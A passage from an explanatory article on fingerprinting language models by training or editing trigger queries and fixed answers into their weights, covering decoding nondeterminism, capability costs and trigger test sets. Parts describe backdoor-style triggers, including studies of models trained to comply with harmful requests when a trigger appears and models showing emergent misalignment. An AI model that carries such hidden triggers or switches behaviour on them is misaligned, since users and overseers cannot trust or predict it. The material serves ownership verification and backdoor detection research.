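2. Find the list of numbers k that represents the query inside the layer, and the list v₀ that the layer's weights W produce from it.
3. Search for a replacement, v*, that would make the wanted answers probable if the layer produced it.
4. Change W so that k produces v*, using only changes that have little effect on unrelated knowledge.

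A small example shows how the last step protects other answers. Suppose k has only two numbers, and is (1, 0) for every unrelated query and (0.6, 0.8) for the key query. An edit that changes only the weight on the second number doesn't affect the unrelated queries. To raise the output for the key query by 4, the edit has to raise that weight by 5, because 0.8 × 5 = 4. If k for the key query were (0.99, 0.14), much closer to the others, the weight would have to rise by about 29. Real layers have thousands of dimensions and unrelated queries vary, so the separation is only approximate.

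The other version, based on a method called RLEdit, trains an auxiliary network to produce the weight changes. An edit to a fact normally has to work however the question is worded, so RLEdit also trains on rewordings of each query. Li, Yi and colleagues removed the rewordings because only the exact key should produce the answer.

### Several answers and a margin

Both versions of MCEdit minimise the same objective:

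L_MC = L_pro + λ_sup × L_sup + λ_reg × L_reg

L_pro raises the probability of the accepted answers to a query, usually five. For N accepted answers, with |yᵢ| standing for the number of tokens in answer yᵢ, it is:

L_pro = −(1/N) × Σ (1/|yᵢ|) × log P(yᵢ | x)

Dividing by |yᵢ| stops long answers from counting more than short ones. If all five answers are single tokens, L_pro is lowest, at 1.61, when each has a probability of 20%. Giving one answer 96% and the others 1% each would raise it to 3.69. The objective therefore spreads the probability over the accepted answers, so a later change to the model that suppresses one may leave the others intact.

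L_sup concerns the margin, which is how much more probable the model finds the wanted token than its strongest rival. For a wanted token y and a rival r, the margin and the penalty are:

m = log P(y) − log P(r)

penalty = max(0, τ − m)

L_sup is the average penalty over the tokens of the answers. The threshold τ was between 1.0 and 1.4, depending on the model and version. With τ = 1, the wanted token has to be at least 2.7 times as probable as the rival to avoid a penalty. Probabilities of 50% and 30% give a margin of 0.51 and a penalty of 0.49, while 70% and 20% give a margin of 1.25 and no penalty. The ordinary loss would keep pushing the wanted token's probability above 70%.

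The margin also equals the difference between the two logits, because both probabilities have the same denominator. If a later change moves every logit by at most 0.4, a margin of 1 shrinks by at most 0.8, so the wanted token stays more probable than its rival. This protects the wording when the program always picks the most probable token. When the program samples at random, a wanted token with a margin of 1 over a single possible rival has a probability of about 73%, and the rival is chosen the other 27% of the time.

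The formula compares y with every other token, including the first tokens of other accepted answers. If five answers start with different tokens, those tokens can't each outscore the others by the required margin, so some penalty always remains at that position. The penalty can reach zero only at later tokens, where each answer has its own preceding text.

The last term, L_reg, penalises the size of the edit. In the AlphaEdit version it is ‖v* − v₀‖² / ‖v₀‖², the squared distance between the new and old lists of numbers divided by the old list's squared distance from zero.

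### How editing compares with fine-tuning

Li, Yi and colleagues put ten key queries into each of three models and sampled 50 replies to each query. Both versions of MCEdit gave an accepted answer every time. When used alone, AlphaEdit had activation rates of 77% on Llama, 16% on Mistral and 57% on Qwen, while RLEdit reached at least 98% on all three. Part of MCEdit's advantage may come from its keys, which were mixed-language phrases, while the other two methods used English ones.

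An experiment on Llama repeated the pruning test to measure the effects of the objective's parts separately. The full AlphaEdit version had an activation rate of 90%. The rate fell to 81.4% with one accepted answer per query, and to 88.8%, or about six fewer replies in 500, without the margin penalty. Accepting several answers contributed much more than the margin, although some of that gain comes from counting more replies as correct. Very high values of τ, or of its weight λ_sup, reduced both the activation rate and the model's scores on other tasks. Too many accepted answers also made the pairing more fragile.

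The comparison with LoRA looks much more favourable to editing. The fine-tuned models gave the right answer only about 60% of the time and lost accuracy on unrelated questions. However, each key query appeared only five times in training, alongside five ordinary examples per key. Li, Yi and colleagues also chose the learning rate to balance installing the pairs against preserving other abilities. Russinovich and Salem trained until every answer was probable enough, and reached average probabilities above 93%. The 60% figure is therefore better evidence about a short training run on a small dataset than about fine-tuning in general.

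Editing isn't noticeably faster either. Inserting ten pairs into the eight-billion-weight Qwen model took 2.9 minutes with one version of MCEdit and 3.8 with the other, compared with 3.1 for LoRA, and both versions needed more memory than LoRA. Researchers have also tested editing on far fewer pairs than the 24,576 that Nasery and colleagues added by fine-tuning. With 200 pairs in Llama, MCEdit's activation rate was 96.8% before anyone modified the model further.

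When a key accepts several answers, compressing the model can change which one it gives, which matters to anyone who needs exact wording. For one of the Llama keys, the fourth accepted answer at first made up nearly 40% of the replies. After Li, Yi and colleagues compressed the model by storing each weight in four bits, that answer disappeared and the second accepted answer rose to more than 40%. The publisher could still recognise the model because both answers were accepted.

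## Getting the same words every time

If the key accepts only one wording, any such change makes the answer wrong. Training can't make any wording certain, because softmax gives every token some probability, however low its logit. A program that draws tokens at random will therefore sometimes draw a wrong one. How often depends on the length of the answer, the program's settings and the computer it runs on.

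### From one token to a whole answer

The probability of getting an answer word for word is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each token has a probability of 0.99, the model produces a 20-token answer exactly about 82% of the time, but a 200-token answer only 13% of the time. The longer answer needs a probability of 0.999 per token to reach 82%. For a 20-token answer to fail only once in a thousand queries, each token needs a probability of about 0.99995.

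Each of these steps takes more training. Raising a token's probability from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies its odds by about ten, so its logit has to rise by another 2.3 relative to the other tokens. Raising the probability to 0.9999 takes 2.3 more.

Token probabilities also vary within a real answer. If nineteen tokens have a probability of 0.999 and one has 0.6, the model produces the whole answer only 59% of the time. The model must also produce the marker that ends the answer, since a reply that gives the right words and then adds a sentence fails a test of exact wording. Russinovich and Salem avoid much of this problem by checking only the opening words of a reply.

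### Temperature and greedy decoding

A setting called temperature controls how random the drawing is. The program divides every logit by the temperature T before it applies softmax:

P(t) = exp(z_t / T) / Σ exp(z_v / T)

A low temperature widens the gaps between the logits, which makes the token with the highest logit more likely. The table shows the effect on the earlier three-token example, with logits of 5, 3 and 1 at every step.

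| Temperature | Probability of the leading token | Probability of drawing it 20 times in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.5% | 0.03% |
| 1 | 86.7% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 98.2% | 69% |
| 0.25 | 99.97% | 99.3% |

Programs can't divide by a temperature of zero, so they treat it as an instruction to take the most probable token at every step. This is called greedy decoding, and it produces the wanted answer as long as the wanted token ranks first at each step. If each of twenty wanted tokens has a probability of 40% and its strongest rival has 30%, random drawing at temperature 1 would produce the whole answer about once in 91 million attempts, but greedy decoding would produce it every time. If a rival leads by 45% to 44% at even one step, however, greedy decoding never produces the answer, though random drawing still might.

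Many programs can also discard unlikely tokens before drawing. A "top-p" setting of 0.95 keeps the most probable tokens, just enough of them for their probabilities to total at least 0.95. A token with a probability of 0.99 reaches that total alone, so the program always draws it. With this setting, the 20-token answer above comes out every time instead of 82% of the time. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) used a top-p of 0.95 and a temperature of 0.7 for their tests of random sampling.

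The person who sends the query can't always choose the sampling settings. Anthropic set the default temperature to 1.0 in an older version of its programming interface, and warned that even at 0.0 the results "will not be fully deterministic". According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, Claude Opus 4.7 no longer accepts sampling settings, so a caller can't ask it for greedy decoding.

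### Why identical queries still get different answers

Even with greedy decoding, which involves no chance, the same query often gets different answers, because computers round after every addition and the result can depend on the order in which numbers are added. Many language models use a 16-bit format called BF16, in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Yuan and colleagues give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives a total that rounds back to 1, and adding 0.0027 to that also rounds to 1.

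A model's logits depend on many such sums, and the order of addition can change with the batch size, which is the number of requests a server processes together. In a large batch, each core of the graphics processor (GPU) can compute complete sums alone. In a small batch, some cores would otherwise be idle, so the software may split each sum between several cores and then add the partial results.

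Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, shows that the variation comes mainly from changes in batch size, which depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Many engineers had blamed cores finishing in an unpredictable order, but repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave identical results down to the last bit.

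To measure the effect, the lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a Qwen model with 235 billion weights, at temperature zero. The replies, each 1,000 tokens long, came in 80 versions, and the most common appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

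Changing the hardware has a larger effect. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran three models on three types of GPU with greedy decoding. Depending on the model and the test, between 31% and 100% of problems produced different text on at least one type. They also found that the standard template for Llama-3.2 puts the current date in the system prompt, so the same question is a different input the next day. In runs that spanned two days, this alone changed the output for up to 37.6% of problems. A publisher who trains key queries into such a model would benefit from varying the date in the training examples.

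The differences between serving systems are regular enough that a system can be identified from its replies. In *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026) ran the same models on 30 combinations of serving program, GPU and attention software, which relates the tokens in a text to one another. ("Fingerprinting" here means identifying the serving system, not using a set of key queries.) They asked each system to answer yes-or-no questions, to repeat rare strings or numbers buried in other text, and to repeat a sentence 100 times. At temperature zero, a classifier given only the replies correctly identified the program, the attention software and the GPU type every time. For one model, 113 prompts were enough. When random sampling obscured the differences, the classifier still identified the serving program 76% to 80% of the time on average.

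This accuracy depends on reference copies of the candidate systems, which an outsider can't build for a company's private software. The result also matters to publishers, because a fixed answer that works every time on their own machines may fail every time on someone else's if the other system consistently favours a different token.

### How much a trained answer can withstand

The wording stays the same if the margin is larger than the numerical disturbance. Cooper and colleagues measured both at each position in a text. In 16-bit arithmetic, switching to another type of GPU typically changed the margin by 0.063. The median margin was between 4 and 19, depending on the model, but about 1% of positions had a margin below 0.1. A long reply contains many such positions, and once one token changes, the text after it can change completely.

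The Feynman replies probably stayed identical for 102 tokens because, at each of those positions, no other token was nearly as likely. The same is true of a well-trained fixed answer. A token with a probability of 0.99 has a margin of at least 4.6 over the next most likely token, more than 70 times the typical change between GPU types.

Switching to a different serving program as well can have a much larger effect. Wimbauer and colleagues asked a Qwen model whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup. The probability of "Yes" was 38% on one system, 50% on a second and 56% on a third, and "No" accounted for almost all the rest. The margin changed by 0.75 between the first and third systems. A margin of 4.6 is six times as large as that change, but the thresholds of 1.0 to 1.4 in MCEdit are less than twice as large. Numerical variation is therefore a small risk for a thoroughly trained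 pair, but a larger one for a pair that started with a narrow margin or was weakened by later changes to the model.

Higher precision reduces the risk of different outputs but never eliminates it. Yuan and colleagues developed LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits but calculates in 32. In Cooper and colleagues' tests, it lowered the share of problems that diverged between GPU types to at most 0.51%. Cooper and colleagues also found that the number of changed tokens is roughly proportional to the size of the disturbance, so ten times the precision gives about a tenth as many changes.

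### What serving software now offers

An operator can remove the effect of batch size by always adding numbers in the same order. Kernels, the small programs that carry out operations on a GPU, are batch-invariant if a request's result doesn't depend on batch size. With Thinking Machines Lab's batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 Feynman replies were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, these kernels increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42.

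SGLang, a widely used serving program, added a deterministic mode based on these kernels the same month. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a test that used prompts of different lengths cut from the same long text. Over 50 trials, the normal mode gave up to 18 different outputs for a single prompt length, while the deterministic mode gave only one for each length. The deterministic mode was about 34% slower on average. vLLM, another common serving program, has an equivalent mode that is still in beta, according to its *Batch Invariance* page. Both modes are off by default.

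Many will hesitate to use deterministic modes because they slow the model down. In *Detent* (2026), Xin, Feng and colleagues tested two larger models, each spread over four GPUs. Each token took 1.6 to 6.3 times as long as normal in SGLang's deterministic mode and 2.8 to 10.3 times as long in vLLM's. One request can also slow down others. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed determinism cut the output of its whole batch by 56%. With the mode off, however, Xin and colleagues found that changing only the load on the server altered SGLang's answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

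Newer methods slow the model much less. Detent keeps the fast kernels but fixes the values that determine which kernel runs, so each token takes 4% to 17% longer than normal. The company DeepSeek built batch-invariant kernels into its software, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the overhead as minimal.

Batch invariance doesn't make different machines produce the same results. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) obtained identical results without special kernels when the GPU model, software, number format, division of the model between GPUs and batch size all stayed the same. The only exceptions Cankaya found were some kernels for weights stored as integers, in which the order of addition depends on which part of the computation finishes first.

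*BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) reports a further exception. On an H100 GPU, the default attention software gave different texts in repeated runs of the same prompt, even with no other request in the batch. In one case, a logit changed from 24.625 to 24.5, the smallest step BF16 can represent for numbers of that size, and two competing tokens swapped places. Disabling that software made the texts identical. An operator who promises exact repetition therefore has to test the particular installation.

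Repeatable output can also be wrong. SGLang lets the caller supply a seed, a number that determines each random draw, so the same query and seed give the same reply even above temperature zero. If the fixed answer has a probability of 82%, about 18% of seeds will produce some other text, and in deterministic mode they will produce it every time until training changes the model's reply.

### Fixing the answer outside the weights

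The service's operator can avoid these difficulties by placing a table of key queries and their fixed answers in front of the model. A program compares each incoming query with the table and, if it finds the same text, returns the stored answer without running the model. Every listed query then gets exactly the chosen words at any temperature and on any hardware, and all other queries reach the model as before. The operator can also correct an answer by editing one entry, whereas changing an answer trained into the model means training or editing the model again.

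The guarantee covers only text that the program treats as the same as a stored key. A trailing space or a curly apostrophe in place of a straight one makes a different string. The program can standardise such details before comparing, but it will still miss a paraphrase. It can also compare the text before the server adds its system prompt, so that a changed date in the prompt doesn't affect the match. The operator also has to decide whether a key should trigger its fixed answer in the middle of a conversation.

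In restricted decoding, the operator lists the permitted replies. At each step of generation, the program finds the tokens that would continue at least one of them and sets the logit of every other token to minus infinity, which reduces its probability to zero. The output is therefore certain to be a permitted reply, and when the list contains several, the model's probabilities affect which one is produced. If the list contains only one, the model contributes nothing, and a lookup table would return the reply faster.

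Restricted decoding can choose a poor reply because the program applies the restriction one token at a time. Suppose the permitted replies are "Access granted" and "Request denied", with one token per word. The model gives "Access" a probability of 60% and "Request" 40%. After "Access", it would nearly always continue with "refused", and gives "granted" only 1%. After "Request", it gives "denied" 90%. The complete reply "Access granted" therefore has a probability of 0.6%, and "Request denied" has 36%. However, restricted decoding at temperature 1 produces "Access granted" 60% of the time, because "granted" is the only permitted token after "Access". With the same restriction, greedy decoding would produce "Access granted" every time.

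Restrictions on form are more common than lists of complete replies. Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* directs developers who need data in a set layout to two features, structured outputs and strict tool use. A layout can require certain fields, but the model still fills them in. Developers can't force Opus 5.5 to use a tool, so strict tool use controls the form of a call only if the model makes one.

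The operator also needs a rule for when to use restricted decoding. If the operator applied the list of permitted replies to every query, the model could no longer answer ordinary questions. Applying it only to key queries requires a program that recognises them, and the exact-match table does this.

### When the answer has to be in the weights

The table is better than training in almost every respect for an operator who controls the service and wants fixed answers to a known list of queries. Training is still useful when the behaviour has to adapt to queries that nobody can list in advance. Even then, a program could detect the trigger string and send the query to a separate model or add instructions to the query.

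Once the weights leave the owner's control, the owner can no longer enforce the table or the restrictions on decoding, because neither is part of the weights. A new operator can leave them out even if the owner supplies them. A trained pair is copied with the weights and works in any program that runs them, unless someone changes the model or filters its input or output, so ownership marks rely on training despite its weaker guarantee.

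The owner must then expect to test a service without knowing its temperature, hardware or batch size. Short answers help because fewer tokens can go wrong. Large margins also help. A thief could raise the temperature to disrupt the answers, but this would also make the service's ordinary replies more erratic.

The owner can also repeat a query. If the service samples at random and gives the whole answer 82% of the time, at least one of three independent attempts will succeed 99.4% of the time. Repetition helps much less if the service uses greedy decoding, because when one attempt fails, the others usually will too. Repetition also gives an unrelated model more chances to match by accident. If such a model has a 1 in 256 chance of giving the assigned answer on each attempt, three attempts raise the chance to about 1 in 86. The owner therefore has to fix the number of attempts in advance and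 include them all when calculating the chance of a false match.

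## What it costs the model's other abilities

Training in a fixed answer changes weights that the model also uses for other tasks, whereas a lookup table leaves the model unchanged. To measure any loss of ability, a publisher can run the same benchmarks (standard sets of questions with known answers) before and after training. The key queries may not be the cause of a lower score, because the ordinary examples in the training set also change the model, and scores vary a little by chance.

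### Telling a real loss from other changes

The publisher can measure how much of the change comes from the ordinary examples by training a control, which is a second copy of the original model trained on those examples alone with the same settings. If the original scores 64%, the control 61% and the model with the key queries 60%, three of the four points lost come from the ordinary examples, so a better choice of examples might recover most of the loss. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained such a control for every set-up in a collection of about 800 models with planted triggers.

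Chance matters most when the loss is small. Suppose training makes a model lose l correct answers and gain g new ones on a test of n questions. The change in its score, and the standard error (the typical size of a change that chance alone would produce), are then:

change = (g − l) / n

standard error ≈ √(g + l) / n

If a model loses 30 correct answers and gains 20 after training, its score on a test of 1,000 questions falls by one point. The standard error is 0.7 points, so the drop is weak evidence of damage. A reader who knows only the two scores has to allow for more variation. If two models each score 60% on the test and their mistakes are unrelated, the standard error of the difference is 2.2 points.

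### How many pairs fit in one model

Nasery and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on up to 24,576 pairs, each with a 16-token key and a one-token answer. They compared three kinds of pair by the model's average score on six tests.

| Key query | Fixed answer | Effect on the average score |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | Random token | Small, even with many pairs |
| English sentence | Random token | Large drop beyond 256 pairs |
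| English sentence | Perinucleus sampling | No large drop at 24,576 pairs |

The last two rows use the same kind of keys, so the difference between them comes from the answers. With both safeguards, the difference was already 5.3 points at 1,024 pairs.

Teaching the model an unrelated answer to an English sentence requires a large adjustment, which is likely to affect its predictions after many other sentences because so much of its other input resembles that sentence. Random tokens are so far from ordinary text that the model can memorise their answers with little effect on useful tasks. But a key has to be very strange to get this benefit. Nasery and colleagues also generated keys that ranged from plain English to near gibberish, gave them all random answers, and found that keys in the middle of the range lowered the score more than plain English did.

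They then made the Perinucleus answers less likely by raising the share of probability that the publisher rules out, which was 80% in the main experiments. The score hardly changed up to 90% but fell sharply beyond that. Choosing among ten candidates instead of three made little difference. The answers in the main experiments had an average probability of 1.4% before training, far higher than an unrelated word would have.

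Longer answers widen the gap. When Nasery and colleagues used unrelated English sentences as the answers to 1,024 keys, the score fell as the sentences got longer. The score fell much less when they chose only the first token by Perinucleus sampling and let the original model write the rest.

Models lose some ability even when the answers are well chosen. On Gemma-9B, Mistral-7B and the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, the loss was about 5% of the original score, or three points for a model that scores 60. Nasery and colleagues describe this loss as low. They chose their training settings by scores on a shortened set of benchmarks, so the reported losses may be slightly smaller than a publisher would see on unrelated tasks.

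Adding more pairs also lowers the average probability of the fixed answers, because the safeguards limit how far the weights can move and more pairs must share that movement. The drop hardly affects greedy decoding at first, with about 99% of the answers correct at both 1,024 and 4,096 pairs. A service that samples at random would give the wrong token more often.

Publishers rarely need thousands of pairs to prove ownership once, but each test can reveal a key that thieves will then block. Publishers who give marked copies to many customers need even more pairs. If every copy had its own keys, three dishonest customers could send each query to all three of their copies and withhold any answer the copies disagreed on. Nasery and colleagues therefore choose at random which pairs go into each copy. In their test, each pair had a 24.3% chance of being included in a given copy, so any three copies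 have about 1.4% of the pairs in common, or 29 out of 2,048. The three copies agree on those answers, so comparing them doesn't expose the keys. In a test with 2,048 copies, a pool of just over 2,048 pairs, or about 500 per copy, was enough to identify at least one of the three customers almost every time.

### Fine-tuning compared with editing

Li, Yi and colleagues, who developed MCEdit, measured how inserting only ten pairs affected a model's other abilities. They tested each model on yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), judging whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), multiple-choice science questions (ARC) and a 100-question general knowledge test (TinyMMLU). They also measured perplexity on Wikipedia text, where lower is better. The table averages their results over Llama, Mistral and Qwen models.

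| Method | Accuracy | Change in points | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 71.06% | – | 8.75 |
| LoRA | 60.17% | −10.89 | 10.81 |
| AlphaEdit | 70.75% | −0.31 | 8.76 |
| RLEdit | 69.89% | −1.17 | 9.31 |
| MCEdit, AlphaEdit version | 71.15% | +0.09 | 8.76 |
| MCEdit, RLEdit version | 70.76% | −0.30 | 9.04 |

Li, Yi and colleagues write that editing lowered accuracy by at most 0.18 percentage points, but their detailed scores show larger drops. RLEdit lowered accuracy by 1.17 points on average and by 2.07 on Llama, and even the RLEdit version of MCEdit lowered it by 0.30. These drops are still small compared with those from LoRA.

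The smallest differences in the table mean very little. One more correct answer on TinyMMLU raises a model's score on that test by one point, which raises the average over three models and four tests by 0.08. The apparent gain from the AlphaEdit version of MCEdit therefore amounts to about one more correct answer. The differences in the Llama experiments with more pairs and longer keys also mean very little, since one TinyMMLU answer changes Llama's average by 0.25 points. Going from 10 pairs to 200 lowered that average from 64.82 to 64.50, and lengthening the keys from two words to five lowered it to 64.35.

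The loss from LoRA is far too large for chance to explain, but it varied between models. Mistral lost between 9 and 15 points on every test. Qwen fell from 80% to 49% on BoolQ and from 77% to 54% on RTE, but lost less than four points on ARC and only one on TinyMMLU. BoolQ and RTE questions have two possible answers, so Qwen's scores on them ended up close to the 50% expected from guessing. It may have become biased toward one of the two answers while keeping most of its knowledge. LoRA also worsened replies to open-ended requests, which another model graded at an average of 6.24 out of ten, compared with 7.06 for the unmodified model.

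The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the keys from that of the other training data. The ordinary examples in the LoRA runs were fifty short factual questions from a public dataset, and a control model trained on those alone could have shown some of the same losses. These were also the short runs that installed only about 60% of the pairs, so the eleven-point loss isn't typical of LoRA. Editing is probably the safer choice for a publisher with ten pairs and no time to tune the training.

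### A test with no room to fall

LoRA training appears to do almost no harm to a model's other abilities in *Backdoor4Good*, where Li, Zhao and colleagues installed four mode triggers separately in each of four models. They conclude that the training did not compromise general reasoning or language understanding. Their evidence includes RTE scores, which were exactly 50% for all sixteen trained models.

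RTE has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. The training destroyed an ability on this test only if the original models scored higher than that. Li, Zhao and colleagues describe the changes from the original models as marginal, which implies that the originals also scored near 50%. Models of this size can normally do better. The three unmodified models that Li, Yi and colleagues tested, with between 3 and 8 billion weights, scored 69% to 77%.

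Even random guessing would produce more varied scores. A model that guesses on 100 two-choice questions gets exactly 50 right only about 8% of the time, so the scores of sixteen such models would vary around 50. Identical scores suggest that every model gave one constant answer to a balanced set of questions, or that the scoring program misread the replies.

Two similar tests are more informative. In MNLI, the model decides whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing gives 33%. The trained models scored 36% to 56%, and some of these scores are too close to 33% to drop much. In SST-2, the model decides whether a film review is positive or negative, so guessing gives 50%. The trained models scored 72% to 99%.

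The SST-2 scores don't support a claim of no loss. Li, Zhao and colleagues describe the scores on these tests as nearly identical across the four tasks within each model, but Qwen scored 86% with the refusal trigger and 72% with the access trigger. Both versions started from the same original model, so at least one differs from it by seven points or more. Llama-2-13B ranged from 98% with the refusal trigger to 88% with the access trigger. In graded conversations, Qwen received 6.72 out of ten with the refusal trigger and 5.86 with the style trigger.

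These differences could come from the triggers or from the ordinary examples, since the access task also teaches the model to give disclaimers when the trigger is absent. Li, Zhao and colleagues used the original models as their baseline, so their comparison can't separate the two causes. A baseline of each model trained on the 200 ordinary examples alone could separate them.

### Several triggers in one model

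Triggers can also interfere with one another. Li, Zhao and colleagues put all four mode triggers into one model and tested whether each still worked. On Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, activation rates stayed close to 100%. On Gemma-2-9B, the refusal, identity and style triggers still worked reliably, but the access trigger became much weaker.

Li, Zhao and colleagues describe Gemma's access trigger as highly reliable on its own, although it had worked only 82% of the time in their main experiment. It was the weakest of the sixteen trained behaviours, so it was probably the easiest to disrupt when the model had to learn three more. They suggest that the behaviours share internal resources and that stronger ones, such as refusal, can suppress weaker ones.

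The behaviours can also conflict in the reply. An unlocked medical answer has to open with "MED_ACCESS: GRANTED" and a refusal with an apology, so no reply can satisfy both triggers. An operator who might use two triggers in the same prompt has to decide which takes priority and include examples of the combination in the training set. Key queries avoid this problem, but the weight changes for one can still interfere with those for another, as the falling probabilities in Nasery and colleagues' larger sets show.

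### Changes that an average hides

The controls in *ToxScreen* revealed changes that an average score would have hidden. Hughes and colleagues trained models with 1 to 70 billion weights to misbehave when a trigger was present, for instance by complying with harmful requests or writing in a very negative tone. They then compared the models' accuracy on four benchmarks with that of the matching controls. Average accuracy differed by at most about 2.5 points, and scores on three of the four benchmarks differed little.

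The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Hughes and colleagues report changes of between −7.5 and +10 points across their models. A ten-point change on one test moves an average of four tests by only 2.5 points, so a publisher who looked only at the average could easily miss it. Models trained to stop refusing harmful requests scored lower than their controls, while models trained to write negatively scored higher. The higher scores aren't necessarily an improvement, since a more negative model may simply reject more statements, including false ones.

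Hughes and colleagues also found that the models had become easier to jailbreak, meaning that other inputs could more easily make them comply with harmful requests. Ordinary knowledge tests can't detect this because they contain no harmful requests. Some of this effect is unsurprising because the models' training data included harmful answers, and it is little evidence of what a fingerprint made of harmless words would do. But an operator who installs a mode trigger that affects refusals needs to test refusals without the trigger.

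A penalty meant to preserve a model's other abilities can instead damage them. In a further experiment, Hughes and colleagues trained the model normally on triggered examples, but on ordinary examples they penalised any departure from the original model's output probabilities and activations, the lists of numbers that pass between its layers. With this penalty, Llama-3.1-8B scored 23% on ARC and 25% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right continuation, while its control scored about 55% and 78%. Both tests normally offer four choices, so the model did about as well as it would have by guessing. The same settings had worked for some smaller models, so a publisher can't assume that this kind of penalty will protect a larger one.

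### How narrow training spreads

Benchmarks also measure little of a model's character. Fine-tuning on a narrow task can change how a model behaves in unrelated conversations. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which training on one kind of bad example makes a model give harmful or hostile answers in many other contexts. Researchers found it in 2025 in models trained to write insecure code. As *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts, most of the effect disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course. The effect therefore depended on the writer's apparent purpose as well as on the code.

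The same work tested Qwen2.5-14B, where training on narrowly harmful data gave a misalignment rate of 27.7%. Before this training, the researchers identified a set of directions in the model's activations that seemed to represent a bad persona. Removing these directions throughout training reduced the rate to zero, and adding them to the original model raised its rate to as much as 45.4%. In this model, the training seems to have strengthened a representation that was already present.

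*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause of the misalignment as contested, with some researchers attributing it to a persona, others to the intent that the data implies, and others to the training process. The form it takes also depends on the kind of data. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice tend to give harmful recommendations.

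Narrow training can leave traces even when the model's ordinary replies look normal. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 fine-tuned models with between 1 and 32 billion weights. Some had learned false facts, others gave bad advice or played a word-guessing game. The procedure was as follows:

1. Run the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 passages of unrelated web text.
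2. Subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's at each of the first five tokens, and average the differences over all the passages.
3. Translate the average difference into related words, or add an amplified copy of it to the fine-tuned model while it writes.

The results often revealed the subject of the training. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the related words included "stocks" and words like "invest". When the amplified difference was added, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista by talking about doubling one's returns. An AI agent given these results identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models, using up to 50 prompts, identified it for 39%.

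Minder and colleagues think the model overfits to whatever all its training examples have in common. If every example is about baking, a constant shift in its activations towards baking lowers the training loss, and the model then applies the shift to other text as well. To test this, they restored the original model's activations along the direction of the shift. This worsened predictions of the training text in all three models they tested, but improved predictions of unrelated text in two of them. The shift had therefore made those two models slightly worse at predicting unrelated text.

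Mixing in unrelated text removed most of the traces. With 40,000 training examples on one subject, adding 4,000 passages of web text weakened the traces considerably, and adding 80,000 brought them close to the level of an unmodified model on one of the two measures. The extra text sometimes weakened the intended training too. In a small Llama model, 4,000 passages removed the traces but also left the false facts less firmly learned.

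### Ten meaningless pairs

A typical fingerprint should be safer than these training sets. It has about ten pairs, while Minder and colleagues used tens of thousands of examples and found that smaller sets left weaker traces. The pairs are usually mixed with ordinary examples. *Instructional Fingerprinting* uses five for every key, and a far lower proportion was enough to weaken the traces. Random characters paired with the word "hedgehog" also suggest no harmful intent or persona, so the leading explanations of emergent misalignment give no reason to expect it here.

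Even meaningless pairs of keys and answers can share a word or subject. Most of the keys in *Instructional Fingerprinting* lead to the same Japanese word, and many of the keys that Li, Yi and colleagues used concern AI models, their owners and their licences. A model could lower its training loss by becoming slightly more likely to produce that word or discuss that subject in general. Varying the answers reduces this risk, as does training on ordinary examples that resemble the keys in form.

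Training data can also carry a trait that no reader would notice. One model that Minder and colleagues examined had acquired a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers. A publisher who picks answers with a hash function or at random is unlikely to introduce such a pattern, but one who has another model write them can't be as sure of avoiding it.

These are reasons to expect small effects from ten pairs, but the experiments on broad changes didn't measure the effects of so small a set, because they used much larger sets with a clear subject. A publisher can measure them by putting the same open-ended questions, without any key, to the original model, the control and the fingerprinted model. All three are necessary because, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* points out, a safety score for the trained model alone also counts faults it had before the training.

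## When the answer appears wrongly or fails to appear

Benchmarks can show that a model has kept its abilities, but they rarely contain anything close to the trigger. A model can therefore pass them all and still give its fixed answer to a customer whose question only resembles the trigger, or fail to give it when the real trigger contains a typing error. To find these faults, the builder needs a test set designed around the trigger.

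### What to put in the test set

The correct response to a test input depends on whether the trigger is a key query or a mode trigger. The table shows what should happen when the phrase "UNIQUE IDENTIFIER" is a key query and when it is a mode trigger that switches on refusals.

| Test input | Example | Key query | Mode trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | "How long should I boil an egg?" | Normal answer | Normal answer |
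| One word changed | "UNIQUE NUMBER" | Normal answer | Normal answer |
| Trigger inside longer text | "Does every row need a UNIQUE IDENTIFIER?" | Normal answer | Refusal |
| Changed case | "unique identifier" | Builder decides | Builder decides |
| Translation | "identifiant unique" | Normal answer | Normal answer |
| Another system prompt | The exact trigger, after an instruction to be brief | Fixed answer | Refusal |

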